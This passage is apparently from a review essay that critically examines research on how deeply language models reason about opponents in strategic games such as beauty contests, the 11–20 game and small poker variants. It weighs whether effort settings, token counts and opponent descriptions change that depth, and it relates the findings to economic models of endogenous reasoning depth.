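Jia and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-R1's high tau in cooperation games to a talent for mutual benefit, but with the payoffs in the example they print, a high tau would go to a model that declined to cooperate. Cooperating yields 8 or 0, and playing safe yields 7 or 5, depending on what the opponent does. Against an opponent who chooses at random, playing safe yields 6 on average and cooperating yields 4. Playing safe is also the best response to an opponent who plays safe, so players at every level from 1 up play safe.

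Their explanation for o1-preview's low tau of 0.14 in the Prisoner's Dilemma also seems doubtful. They argue that worst-case reasoning made it too cautious for games that reward trust. But a cautious player defects, because cooperating risks a payoff of 0 and defecting guarantees at least 1. The fit also counts defecting as strategic, so a consistently cautious model would have scored well.

In the 11–20 game, however, a model that follows the worst-case rule will request 20, the only request that guarantees 20 shekels, and so appear to be at level 0. This could account for some of o1-preview's shallow choices in Kader and Lee's experiment, though they did not analyse its written reasoning.

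### Do longer chains lead to better decisions?

Jia and colleagues also counted the tokens that the three leading models generated, and concluded that longer reasoning chains do not consistently lead to better decisions. The table shows the mean number of tokens per answer, with tau in brackets.

| Game | o1-preview | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 7,747 (4.74) | 8,938 (1.31) | 10,980 (0.08) |
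| Cooperation | 3,198 (2.80) | 5,967 (3.55) | 1,765 (3.55) |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3,473 (0.14) | 5,944 (3.35) | 2,318 (2.72) |

In the competitive game, the model with the shortest reasoning chains had the highest tau and the model with the longest had the lowest. In the cooperation game, DeepSeek-R1 matched o3-mini with less than a third of the tokens. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, o3-mini wrote the most and had the highest tau.

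Jia and colleagues interpret long reasoning chains as a sign of hesitation. In the competitive game, DeepSeek-R1 often expressed doubt about its conclusions and repeated its earlier reasoning. This interpretation fits the data, but it means that difficult decisions may lengthen the chains, rather than long chains making the decisions worse. All three models wrote far more in the competitive game than in the other two.

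Nine averages from three models can't show whether any one of them would choose better with a longer chain. Individual answers varied enough in length to examine this more closely, with o1-preview using between 3,994 and 14,858 tokens on the competitive game. But the researchers report only the mean, minimum and maximum lengths, and do not compare the choices that followed o1-preview's short and long chains.

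Their test of chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers, does compare each model with itself. They highlight two results from the basic competitive game, where the prompt raised Claude 3 Opus's tau from 1.13 to 4.26 and lowered GPT-4o's from 1.54 to 0.51. In their account, Claude 3 Opus started with a sound strategy and corrected its arithmetic along the way, while GPT-4o started from a false assumption about its opponent and kept building on it.

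The prompt raised GPT-4o's tau in nine of the 13 games and lowered Claude 3 Opus's in nine of the 12 with an estimate, so these examples are not typical of the two models. Across all eleven standard models, tau rose in 68 cases and fell in 73. Asking a standard model to reason step by step therefore had no consistent effect on estimated depth in these games.

An earlier version of the study suggested that the prompt helps mainly when a model's tau starts low, but noise could produce the same pattern. Each estimate is based on only 30 choices, so an unusually low tau will tend to be higher when measured again, and an unusually high one lower, even if the prompt has no effect. The conference version reports only that the prompt's effect is mixed.

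### What else differs between the models

Kader and Lee consider training in step-by-step reasoning the most likely explanation for the gap they found. Their comparison can't separate the effect of such training from other differences between the models. GPT-4 came out in 2023, over a year before o1-preview, and Claude Sonnet 4 belongs to a later generation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newer models may have learned from more text about these games, and may differ in size and in how their developers refined them after the main training.

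Even if reasoning training did cause the gap, the extra tokens might not be responsible. Reinforcement learning, often on mathematics and coding problems, could make models better at calculating a best response even when they write little. A closer comparison would be between the same reasoning model with and without a long chain of thought. Users can switch off Claude Sonnet 4's thinking, but Kader and Lee tested it only with thinking on.

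Two pairs of models in Jia and colleagues' data come closer to isolating the effect of reasoning training. DeepSeek built the reasoning model R1 and the standard model V3 on the same base model. R1 had a higher tau than V3 in ten of the 13 games, and its average tau was 2.5, compared with 0.9 for V3.

However, one of the tables probably has the names R1 and V3 swapped. R1 and o3-mini have identical values of tau in the cooperation games, so their precision estimates should match too, but in the published figures V3's precision matches o3-mini's in those games and R1's does not.

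The other pair is Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version, which DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning. The distilled version had a higher tau in four games and a lower tau in seven. Learning to write long chains of reasoning did not reliably make this small model reason deeper about its opponents, though imitating another model's reasoning is a weaker form of training than the reinforcement learning that produced R1.

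The distinction between reasoning and standard models is also becoming less clear. Kader and Lee note that developers may train newer standard models on the output of reasoning models, which could give them some of the same strategic ability. The newest model in these comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4, dates from May 2025, so the gaps in the tables may not apply to later models.

Comparing the long and short answers of a single model would remove the differences in training. But a model tends to write more when it is unsure, so its long answers could be worse even if the extra reasoning helped. Researchers avoid this problem by changing the model's effort setting themselves while keeping the game and the prompt the same.

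## Raising the effort setting of one model

A higher effort setting makes an agent reason more deeply about its opponent only if the model writes more tokens and uses them for further levels of reasoning instead of rechecking earlier ones. The model must also choose its action at the deeper level. Even then, it earns more only if the opponent behaves as it expects.

A direct test would run one model at every effort setting in the 11–20 game and record how many tokens it writes, what it expects its opponent to request, and what it then requests. Experiments on arithmetic and logic, on stories about mistaken beliefs, and on card games have each tested part of this sequence.

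### From the setting to the tokens

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, two open reasoning models from OpenAI, on 448 problems at low, medium and high effort. The problems covered six tasks: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, checking whether statements are consistent, working out an order from comparisons, and judging causes in short stories. The models always picked their most likely next token, so differences between runs should come from the effort setting rather than chance.

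On arithmetic, both models wrote about as many tokens at high effort as at low effort. The setting changed the token count more on tasks that needed longer reasoning, such as the consistency and ordering problems. Even on those problems, the change was small compared with the roughly tenfold differences between tasks.

Hu and Wang conclude that the effort setting caps how much the model can write, and that the model learns during training how much to write on each kind of problem. They also found that the models used more tokens on tasks that take people longer, with a correlation of about 0.89 at all three settings. Within arithmetic, the models nearly always wrote more on the harder type of problem, such as sums with three numbers instead of two.

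If the effort setting only caps the number of tokens a model can use, raising it should have little effect in a beauty contest, where each step of reasoning takes few tokens. A model that stops at level 2 with thousands of tokens left did not stop because of the cap, so raising the cap should not make it reason further.

However, the experiment does not directly show a ceiling. A ceiling would cut off only long chains of reasoning, so on hard problems the low-effort chains should bunch just below some limit. Hu and Wang infer the ceiling from small changes in average length, but the changes would also be small if the models mostly ignored the setting. They tested two models from one family, and none of their tasks involved an opponent. Still, their results make it unsafe to assume that "high effort" means more reasoning, so experimenters have to count the tokens.

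The setting also differs between companies. An earlier version of *GENSTRAT* notes that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 have a budget of reasoning tokens, while the Gemini models it tested have a thinking mode that is either on or off. Turning that mode on is a much larger change than raising a budget that the model may not use.

### From tokens to levels of belief

Longer reasoning has a clearer effect on how models answer questions about stories in which characters hold beliefs about each other's beliefs, though it does not always help. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on three sets of these questions. In the hardest set, HiToM, the stories describe people who move an object around and leave the room at different times.

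In one story, Sophia moves a green pepper to a blue bottle and leaves, and Jacob leaves a minute later. Lily then moves the pepper to a green pantry. The zero-order question is where the pepper really is, and one first-order question is where Jacob thinks it is. One second-order question is where Lily thinks Jacob thinks it is. The answer to that is the blue bottle, because Lily saw Jacob leave before she moved the pepper. HiToM's questions go up to the fourth order, and some of its characters deceive each other.

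These questions resemble the chain of expectations in level-k reasoning, but each question fixes the depth and the model doesn't have to choose a move. They test how many levels a model can track, not how many it would use in a game.

Gong and colleagues ran OpenAI's o3 on HiToM at different effort settings, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% at the lowest setting to 69.3% at the highest. Higher effort also lowered the accuracy of o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. On the two easier sets, which stop at the first or second order, effort made almost no difference.

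Accuracy by order is reported only once for each model, so it is unclear whether the drop in accuracy from higher effort came on the deepest questions. The figures do show how quickly accuracy falls with depth. Qwen3 is an open model whose thinking can be switched on or off, so the paired Qwen3 rows compare the same model with and without thinking.

| Model | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
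|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99.6% | 91.2% | 73.3% | 62.5% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 100% | 77.5% | 60.0% | 57.9% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 97.1% | 62.9% | 54.6% | 37.9% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 85.0% | 67.9% | 42.1% | 24.6% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 84.6% | 66.7% | 52.9% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.8% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 29.2% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.9% | 65.0% | 60.0% | 63.3% | 60.8% |

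Thinking helped the larger Qwen3 model at every order, and most at the third. It made little difference to the smaller model up to the first order and lowered its accuracy from the second order on. DeepSeek-V3, a standard model, did about as well on fourth-order questions as on second-order ones. A model that tracks beliefs one level at a time would probably do worse on the fourth-order questions, so DeepSeek-V3 may have used a shortcut.

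Qwen3-32B answered 58 fourth-order questions correctly both with and without thinking, 49 only with thinking, and 39 only without it. Gong and colleagues take this as evidence that the two modes have complementary strengths. But two runs that each involve some guessing would also succeed on different questions, and the gap between 49 and 39 is small enough to be chance.

They then limited how long the open models could think, forcing a model to answer when it reached the limit. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 70.6% on HiToM, compared with 48.1% without a limit and 55.8% with thinking off. In another test, they stopped the reasoning once a model had repeatedly written "wait", a word that often precedes another round of checking. This raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning from 57.1% to 70.1%, but barely changed Qwen3-32B's score.

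Some written reasoning helped. Asking DeepSeek-V3 to reason step by step raised its score from 66.5% to 72.3%, and the same prompt raised Qwen3-32B's score with thinking off from 52.5% to 64.7%. Gong and colleagues conclude that moderate reasoning works best on hard questions, and that too much leads models to abandon correct answers.

The experiment's output limit may be a more mundane explanation. Wherever a model allowed it, Gong and colleagues capped answers at 2,048 tokens, about 8,000 characters of ordinary English. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, so many of them may have hit the cap before the model named a location. Limiting the model's thinking would then help simply because it leaves room for an answer. If the cap also counted o3's hidden reasoning, a higher effort setting would have used up more of it.

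Other results fit both explanations. Each HiToM question comes with a list of 15 possible locations, and removing the list raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 54.9% to 69.1%. Gong and colleagues show an example in which a model abandons its deduction and searches the list for an option it can justify. Such searches could mislead the model, but they also use tokens. Repeating the experiment with a much higher token cap would separate the two explanations. Until then, the drop in o3's accuracy is weak evidence that further reasoning makes a model worse at tracking beliefs.

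A model can use extra tokens for reasoning that doesn't simulate other players. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, asked models to predict the outcomes of 121 board games, most of them new variants of tic-tac-toe, before any play. When they examined DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, they found that it played through some of the games move by move, but more often relied on analogies with familiar games or tried to calculate the expected payoff mathematically.

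### From effort to winnings

*GENSTRAT* compares effort settings by how much a model wins. Its games are two-player, zero-sum card games with hidden hands and betting, similar to very small versions of poker. It tested four models at low and high effort, pairing each low-effort match with a high-effort match in which the same model played the same opponent with the same cards in the same order. The opponent was either Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the stronger models in the tournament, or Gemma-4-31B, an average one.

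The gain is the model's margin over its opponent at high effort minus its margin at low effort, in chips per game.

| Model | Pairs of matches | Average gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 104 | +0.37 | −0.31 to +1.21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94 | +0.19 | 0.00 to +0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32 | +0.06 | −1.83 to +2.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 | +0.53 | +0.40 to +0.60 |

All four estimates are positive, which would happen about one time in 16 if effort made no difference. Only the gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro is statistically significant, and it comes from three games. The researchers calculated the intervals by resampling the games. An interval calculated this way from three games can't extend beyond the smallest and largest of the three average gains, so it is weak evidence of how much the model would gain in other games.

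The other intervals are too wide to rule out either no effect or a large one. Claude Sonnet 4.6's gain of 0.37 would matter if real, because its overall tournament rating was only 0.40 chips above Gemma-4-31B's. Confirming a gain of that size would take roughly four times as many pairs, preferably spread over more games.

The estimates also changed between versions of the paper. An earlier version used 620 pairs and reported significant gains for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and the GPT-5 model. The current version excludes matches on nine games in which the program had loaded a default variant instead of the benchmark game. Without those matches, GPT-5.4's gain fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, but its interval now touches zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain fell from 0.53 to 0.06.

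The researchers don't report token counts with these gains, so a small gain could mean that the model wrote little more at high effort, or that it wrote much more but improved only slightly.

### Why winnings are not depth

A model can win more chips at these games without reasoning further about its opponent. It might calculate the odds for its own hand more accurately, or plan better for later rounds. In the tournament, the six strongest models led the three weakest by about 1.9 more chips in the games where the best move depended most on how the deal unfolded than in the games where it depended least. Their lead was smaller in games where the best move depended more on the opponent's strategy.

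A model can also do well by playing the equilibrium, which in a zero-sum game protects it against any opponent. In 24 games that the researchers had solved, 99% of the moves OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose lost nothing against equilibrium play.

In one three-card game, a model can reason well and still lose. A player's position reveals who holds the queen, so anyone who bets against the queen must hold the jack or the king. Astra and GPT-5.4 both worked out the equilibrium, in which a player with the king always bets, a player with the jack bluffs with probability 9/13, and the player with the queen does equally well by calling or folding.

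The weaker Llama-3.3-70B called with the queen every time, so Astra lost six chips whenever it bluffed. Astra ranked first overall, but its rating in this game was almost a chip below the average. GPT-5.4 folded the queen, which was right because its opponents almost never bluffed. Both models carried the strategic reasoning through to the end, but whether they won depended on how accurate their assumptions about their opponents were.

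To test the value of knowing the opponent, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma-4-31B write programs that played the games. Other models then played against these programs, sometimes with the program and a plain description of it in their prompt. Including these raised the models' winnings by an average of 0.72 chips per game (interval 0.19 to 1.30). That is more than any estimated gain from higher effort, though the games and opponents differed.

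In five of the solved games, the researchers could score each model's result from 0, the worst possible reply to the program, to 1, the best. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 1 when they could see the program and between 0.7 and 0.8 when they could not. Both models could calculate a best response once they knew the program.

The models lacked information about their opponents, and more tokens may not help much with that. In the main tournament, each model made only two or three moves per match on average, so it had little to learn from within a single match.

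### What the models wrote about their opponents

*GENSTRAT* also examined whether reasoning about the opponent was associated with higher winnings. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the visible reasoning behind thousands of moves, including moves by the low-effort versions, and the analysis used 9,778 of them. Gemini awarded a maximum of three points for each of three skills: using the player's own hand as evidence, planning ahead, and modelling the opponent.

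The opponent-modelling score was 0 if the model ignored the opponent, 1 if it mentioned the opponent but treated its behaviour as fixed, 2 if it predicted the opponent's likely action, and 3 if it considered what the opponent expected. The score is a coarse measure of stated depth, because a model that wrote out two levels of reasoning would score 3, the same as one that wrote out five.

If a skill matters, an extra point for it should be worth more in games that depend on it. The researchers compared the third of games that depended most on each skill with the third that depended least. An extra point for reasoning about the hand was worth 0.59 chips more in the games that depended most on it, and for planning the difference was 0.69 chips. For opponent modelling it was only 0.08 chips, well within the margin of error. Four judges from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI later scored the same 869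 reasoning texts, and each judge's scores showed the same pattern.

Reasoning about opponents may still be useful. With a standard error of 0.21, the true difference for opponent modelling could be anything from about −0.3 to +0.5 chips. Models may also have written more about the opponent when they faced a difficult decision, which would hide a benefit. The judges saw only the visible reasoning, so a model that reasoned about its opponent in hidden tokens could get a low score for it.

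The analysis also relates the scores to winnings, not to the effort setting. A more direct test would compare one model's reasoning at low and high effort on the same deals and check whether it considered the opponent's expectations more often at high effort.

### When better analysis makes worse predictions

More reasoning can make a model better at analyzing a game but worse at predicting the people who play it. Collins and colleagues compared the models' predictions for their board games with those of about 20 people per game. In the 78 games where they could estimate the outcome under optimal play, they also compared the models' predictions with that outcome. They measured agreement with R², which is 1 when one set of values accounts for all the variation in the other and 0 when it accounts for none.

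Asking standard models to reason before they answered moved them closer to the optimal outcomes. R² rose from 0.31 to 0.38 for GPT-4, from 0.19 to 0.30 for Llama-3.1-70B and from 0.35 to 0.40 for DeepSeek-V3. People scored 0.62. Among reasoning models at medium effort, o3 reached 0.71 and GPT-5 0.82.

GPT-5's predictions were closer to optimal play than o3's, but matched people's predictions less well. The two models differ in much more than inference compute, so this isn't evidence that raising the effort setting of either one would have the same effect. It does suggest how deeper analysis could hurt an agent that plays against people, since the agent might expect them to play better than they do. When Collins and colleagues instructed the models to judge the games differently, they could bring o3 closer to the optimal outcomes but had more trouble getting GPT-5 to judge like a novice.

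## The depth models can reach and the depth they choose

A player who can follow a chain of expectations for ten steps may still base its move on only the first two. Researchers can separate the depth a model can reach from the depth it chooses by varying what they tell it about its opponent. If they tell it the opponent's level, it only has to work through the steps and reply. Otherwise, it also has to estimate how many steps the opponent is likely to take.

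### When the model knows its opponent's level

Zhang and Sarkar tested four models against opponents at levels 0 to 9. The correct reply is always one level above the opponent, so the test covered levels 1 to 10. Each model had 20 attempts at each level in each of four games, including the modified 11–20 game and Ring 11–20.

The third game was an all-pay auction. Two players bid from 0 to 10 for a prize worth 12, and both pay their bids. A cautious level-0 player bids 0, and a player at each higher level bids one more than the level below.

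The fourth was a version of the Nash demand game, in which two players each demand part of a prize of 20. Both get what they demanded if the total is 20 or less. If the total is higher, the player with the lower demand gets 80% of that demand and the other gets nothing. A greedy level-0 player demands 20, and each level undercuts the last by one until level 9 demands 11. At level 10, undercutting again by demanding 10 would earn 8, so the player does better to demand 9, which brings the total to 20.

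The first figure in each table cell is the percentage of correct replies when the prompt described the opponent's level. The second is the percentage when the model was given 30 of the opponent's past moves instead.

| Model | 11–20 | All-pay auction | Nash demand | Ring 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
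| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

When the level was described, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek usually chose exactly the right number, at depths far beyond the two or three steps most people take. Qwen and DeepSeek did so even in Ring 11–20, where a model can't reach the later levels by repeating its first step. Gemma did worse there, with most of its errors at levels 9 and 10.

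Sonnet 4.6 was right only about half the time, but it was within one level of the right answer in at least 91% of trials in every game. It mostly chose correctly up to level 4 and then tended to stop one step short, though the steps it wrote were correct best responses. Against a level-5 opponent in the 11–20 game, for example, stopping one step short means predicting that the opponent will request 62 instead of 60, and so requesting 60 instead of 58.

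The prompt also changes at level 4, where Sonnet's errors begin. It describes opponents at levels 0 to 3 in words, such as "a basic strategic thinker" who assumes that the other player is naive. From level 4 up, it gives the opponent's level as a number and explains how the levels work. A model that took "Level 5" to be its own level rather than its opponent's would make the same mistake as Sonnet. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effects of wording and depth.

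They did not vary inference compute either. They requested the default effort for Gemma and Qwen and sent no reasoning setting for Sonnet and DeepSeek. The experiment therefore shows how deeply these models can reason at ordinary settings, but not whether Sonnet would have counted correctly with more reasoning.

### When the model must infer the level from past moves

Sonnet did better in the 11–20 game and Ring 11–20 when it had to infer the opponent's behaviour from past moves. This task requires much less recursion, because a model can find the opponent's most common number and work out the best response in one step, whatever the opponent's level. A correct reply to a level-8 opponent then counts as level 9, although the model may never have considered levels 1 to 7.

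Scores fell sharply in the other two games, and Zhang and Sarkar conclude that models are much worse at inferring depth from an opponent's play. But much of the drop may come from the scoring. The past moves include noise, so an opponent often departs from the number its level prescribes, yet the researchers counted a reply as correct only if it was the best response to that number.

In the Nash demand game, for example, a level-5 opponent under the researchers' formula demands 15 only about 49% of the time, even at the lowest of their three noise settings (the one in the table). It demands 14 about 25% of the time and less than 14 nearly all the rest of the time. The reply scored as correct is 14, which earns 11.2 if the opponent demands 15 but usually nothing if the opponent demands less. A demand of 14 earns about 5.5 on average, while a demand of 12 earns about 8.4.

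The most profitable demand also differs from the "correct" one at every other level, though only barely at level 9. A model that replied perfectly to the noisy opponent would have scored close to zero, as all four models did.

The auction fits this explanation even better. Against opponents at levels 1 to 8, the most profitable bid is one higher than the bid scored as correct. A model that always made the most profitable bid would be exactly right against one opponent in ten and within one level against nine in ten. The four models were exactly right in 10% to 18% of trials and within one level in 78% to 90%. The paper does not list the models' bids, but readers should be able to check in the released logs whether the models were responding to the noise.

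Zhang and Sarkar also recorded how often a model's reasoning described the opponent as thinking about the model's own choice, which they call mentalizing. The accuracy figures below combine all four games and all three noise settings.

| Model | Accuracy without mentalizing | Accuracy with mentalizing | Share of trials with mentalizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 10.4% | 21.4% | 65.7% |
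| Gemma 4 31B | 15.7% | 20.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 12.4% | 29.6% | 28.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.3% | 40.3% | 6.0% |

Every model was more accurate when it mentalized, and Zhang and Sarkar conclude that mentalizing improves performance. But nobody assigned mentalizing to some trials and not others, so the gap may have another cause. The models may have described the opponent's expectations more often when the past moves formed a clear pattern, which also makes the right reply easier to find. Accuracy also varies so much between games that mentalizing more often in the easier ones would produce the same gap.

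In the researchers' own figures, Sonnet mentalized least and had the highest overall accuracy, about 21% compared with 17% or 18% for the others. This contradicts their claim that better models mentalize more. A better test would instruct a model to consider the opponent's expectations in a random half of the trials.

### Where models stop when they are free to choose

Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli tested how deeply models can reason and how deeply they choose to, using the same eight models for both. They first told each model how deeply its opponent would reason in three games: a beauty contest, the 11–20 game and a table of payoffs with unlabelled actions. Most models could give the best response at fairly deep levels, and the reasoning models did so more reliably than the standard ones.

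The number of tokens a model wrote did not predict its accuracy. Arithmetic mattered more, at least in the beauty contest, where an answer counted as correct if it was within 5% of the right number. Widening the margin to 10% often raised scores noticeably. The researchers suggest giving agents a calculator, which would use less compute than a longer chain of reasoning. But they compared average token counts across models that differ in many other ways, so a longer chain might still help an individual model.

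The models then choose freely in a beauty contest with unfamiliar numbers. Eleven players each name a number from 1,250 to 8,761, and the target is 90% of the average. If level 0 is the midpoint, about 5,006, then levels 1 to 4 are roughly 4,505, 4,054, 3,649 and 3,284. A player would need more than a dozen steps to reach the equilibrium of 1,250.

The table summarises 100 trials per model. It compares the number of steps a model wrote with the step at which its final choice first appeared. A model backtracked if it continued past its final choice and then returned to it.

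| Model | Most common level | Tau | Steps written | Step of final choice | Trials with backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 21% |
| Claude 3.7, thinking on | 3 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.4% |
| o3-mini | 9 | 7.1 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0% |
| Claude 3.7, thinking off | 4 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 0% |
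| Qwen3-32B | 4 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 1 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 2% |

Six of the eight models most often chose level 3 or 4, although most could reason deeper when told to. Only o3-mini usually chose a deeper level, level 9, and it wrote only about three steps. Its effective depth was more than twice its stated depth, so it must have skipped some steps or done them without showing them.

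Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli call the backtracking "overthinking", but the examples they print look more like sensible adjustments. In one, Claude 3.7 reasoned down to 3,285, decided that most players would stop between levels 1 and 3, and went back up to 3,650. In another, it estimated a realistic mix of players and chose 3,424, which falls between two levels. The extra steps changed what the model knew about the game, and its view of the other players determined how many of those steps it used.

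The closest thing to a test of inference compute in the table is the comparison of Claude 3.7 with and without thinking. With thinking on, its tau was 3.7 instead of 5.0, and it backtracked more often. DeepSeek-R1 also had a lower tau than its standard counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. The study gives no confidence intervals for tau, and all the models wrote out some reasoning in this test, so the differences could be noise. They don't suggest that more reasoning leads a model to choose a greater depth.

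Models stopped reasoning in a different way in the 11–20 game. Its levels run in a cycle, so a model that keeps reasoning never reaches a final number. Some models looked for the equilibrium instead but did not randomise their choices as it requires. For instance, o3-mini reasoned that every request from 15 to 20 would earn 20 on average and chose 15 because it was the lowest. Tripling the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, hardly changed this.

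### How the opponent's identity changes depth

The strongest evidence that models limit their own depth comes from Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli, who changed only the description of the opponent in the standard two-thirds beauty contest. The table gives the average step at which each model's final choice first appeared in its reasoning, with a maximum of 10.

| Model | No description | Human | Language model | Expert | Itself |
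|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 9.6 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude 3.7, thinking on | 3.8 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 7.9 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 10 | 10 |
| o3-mini | 10 | 3.6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude 3.7, thinking off | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.2 | 5.3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.7 | 2.9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 7.6 | 2.1 | 10 | 5.8 | 10 |

Changing a word or two moved o3 from level 2 to the equilibrium. It could reach the equilibrium all along but did so only against opponents it predicted would do the same. Even o3-mini, which went straight to the equilibrium when it had no information about its opponent, most often chose level 2 against humans. Its unusual depth elsewhere is probably due to predicting that unknown opponents will reason deeply too.

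Some models also produced the argument that other language models would probably play one level above people because they learn from human writing, and that the best reply was therefore one level higher still.

Thinking seems to have made Claude 3.7 more sensitive to its opponent. With thinking on, its average depth was slightly lower against humans and about two steps higher against experts. DeepSeek-R1 likewise distinguished between opponents that DeepSeek-V3 treated much the same. The sample of models is small, but the pattern suggests that extra reasoning may change how a model adjusts its depth to the opponent more than it changes the average depth.

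*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) found similar shifts in a larger set of beauty contests. The researchers recreated 16 versions from five earlier studies of people and collected 50 answers to each from Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. In Nagel's two-thirds contest, people had averaged 36.7, while the models' averages ranged from 2.8 for Llama to 22.2 for GPT-4o mini.

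They also varied the opponents. The other players were first-year economics students in one version and people attending game theory conferences in another. In two more versions, they had either low or high scores on the cognitive reflection test, a short quiz in which the obvious answers are wrong. The table gives the average number chosen with a multiplier of two-thirds. The comparable human averages were 29.3 for the students and 19.0 for the conference audiences.

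| Model | Students | Conference audience | Low test scores | High test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.1 | 20.5 | 30.4 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.7 | 21.6 | 23.9 | 19.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.6 | 15.3 | 27.9 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.3 | 7.4 | 24.9 | 0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.9 | 0.7 | 23.1 | 0.5 |

Every model chose lower numbers against the more sophisticated group. Gemini and Llama changed the most, and GPT-4o mini hardly adjusted to the conference audience.

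These shifts are harder to interpret because the prompt also told each model that it belonged to the same group as its opponents and had the same skills and intelligence. A model that chose a high number among people with low test scores may have been predicting their choices or playing the part of someone with a low score. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli described only the opponent, so their results are easier to interpret.

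Rewording the prompt can also shift a model's estimated depth by as much as many models differ from each other. When Alekseenko and colleagues paraphrased the prompt, GPT-4o mini's average guess in Nagel's contest rose from 22.2 to 33.5, which is one full level shallower, while Gemini's fell from 14.9 to 7.5.

Model size also had a large effect. Among older Llama models in the same contest, the average answer was 53.0 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 34.1 for the 70-billion model and 17.7 for the 405-billion model. The smallest model's answers are what random guessing would produce, so it probably lacked the capacity to reason deeper. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* places its agents between levels 0 and 1 in the beauty contest, lower than human players in earlier experiments.

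### Stopping because of cost or because of the opponent

Economists have a model that separates these two reasons for a shallow choice. Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, treat a player as if she weighs the value of each further step against the mental cost of taking it. If v(k) is the value of step k and c(k) is its cost, she stops at the first step k for which

c(k) ≤ v(k) and c(k+1) > v(k+1)

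This is her cognitive bound, the furthest she understands the game. She looks only one step ahead, because she can't know what she would learn from steps she has not yet taken.

Later steps may also take less effort than earlier ones. A player who notices that every step is the same calculation can take all the remaining steps with almost no extra effort, so a small increase in the stakes may be enough to move her from step 3 to the equilibrium. This would explain why so few people stop at a fourth or fifth step.

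Her action depends on her opponent as well. In the simplest version of the model, if she thinks the opponent's bound is m, she plays at level

k = min(her own bound, m + 1)

Suppose a player's bound is four steps of reasoning. Against an opponent she expects to stop after one step, she plays at level 2 because she only needs to think one step further. Against an opponent who can reason for six steps, she plays at level 4 because another step would take her too much effort.

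Incentives affect the two cases differently. Alaoui and Penta use a version of the 11–20 game in which the bonus for undercutting the opponent can be 20 or a larger amount, such as 80. A larger bonus makes the reasoning more valuable without making it harder. If a player stops because further reasoning takes too much effort, raising her bonus can deepen her play. If she stops because she thinks her opponent is shallow, raising only her own bonus doesn't change her play, but raising the opponent's bonus can deepen it, because she then expects the opponent to think harder.

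Alaoui and Penta tested this with students grouped by degree subject or test score. The students played at deeper levels when the stakes were higher and when they believed their opponents were more sophisticated. Beliefs about the opponent mattered more when the stakes were low. People therefore seem to stop for both reasons.

Experiments that strain people's capacity to think support the same conclusion. In their review of the human evidence, Alekseenko and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Leder and colleagues in which players under stress chose higher numbers. Castagnetti and colleagues found in 2023 that anger lowered people's level of reasoning, while sadness had little effect. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier reported in 2021 that people who deliberated longer tended to choose numbers associated with more steps.

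Strain seems to make players choose higher numbers by lowering their cognitive bound, but it could also do so by changing their beliefs. A stressed player who knows that everyone else is stressed too has good reason to expect shallower reasoning from them. The link with deliberation time is only a correlation, since people who are good at the game may enjoy thinking about it for longer.

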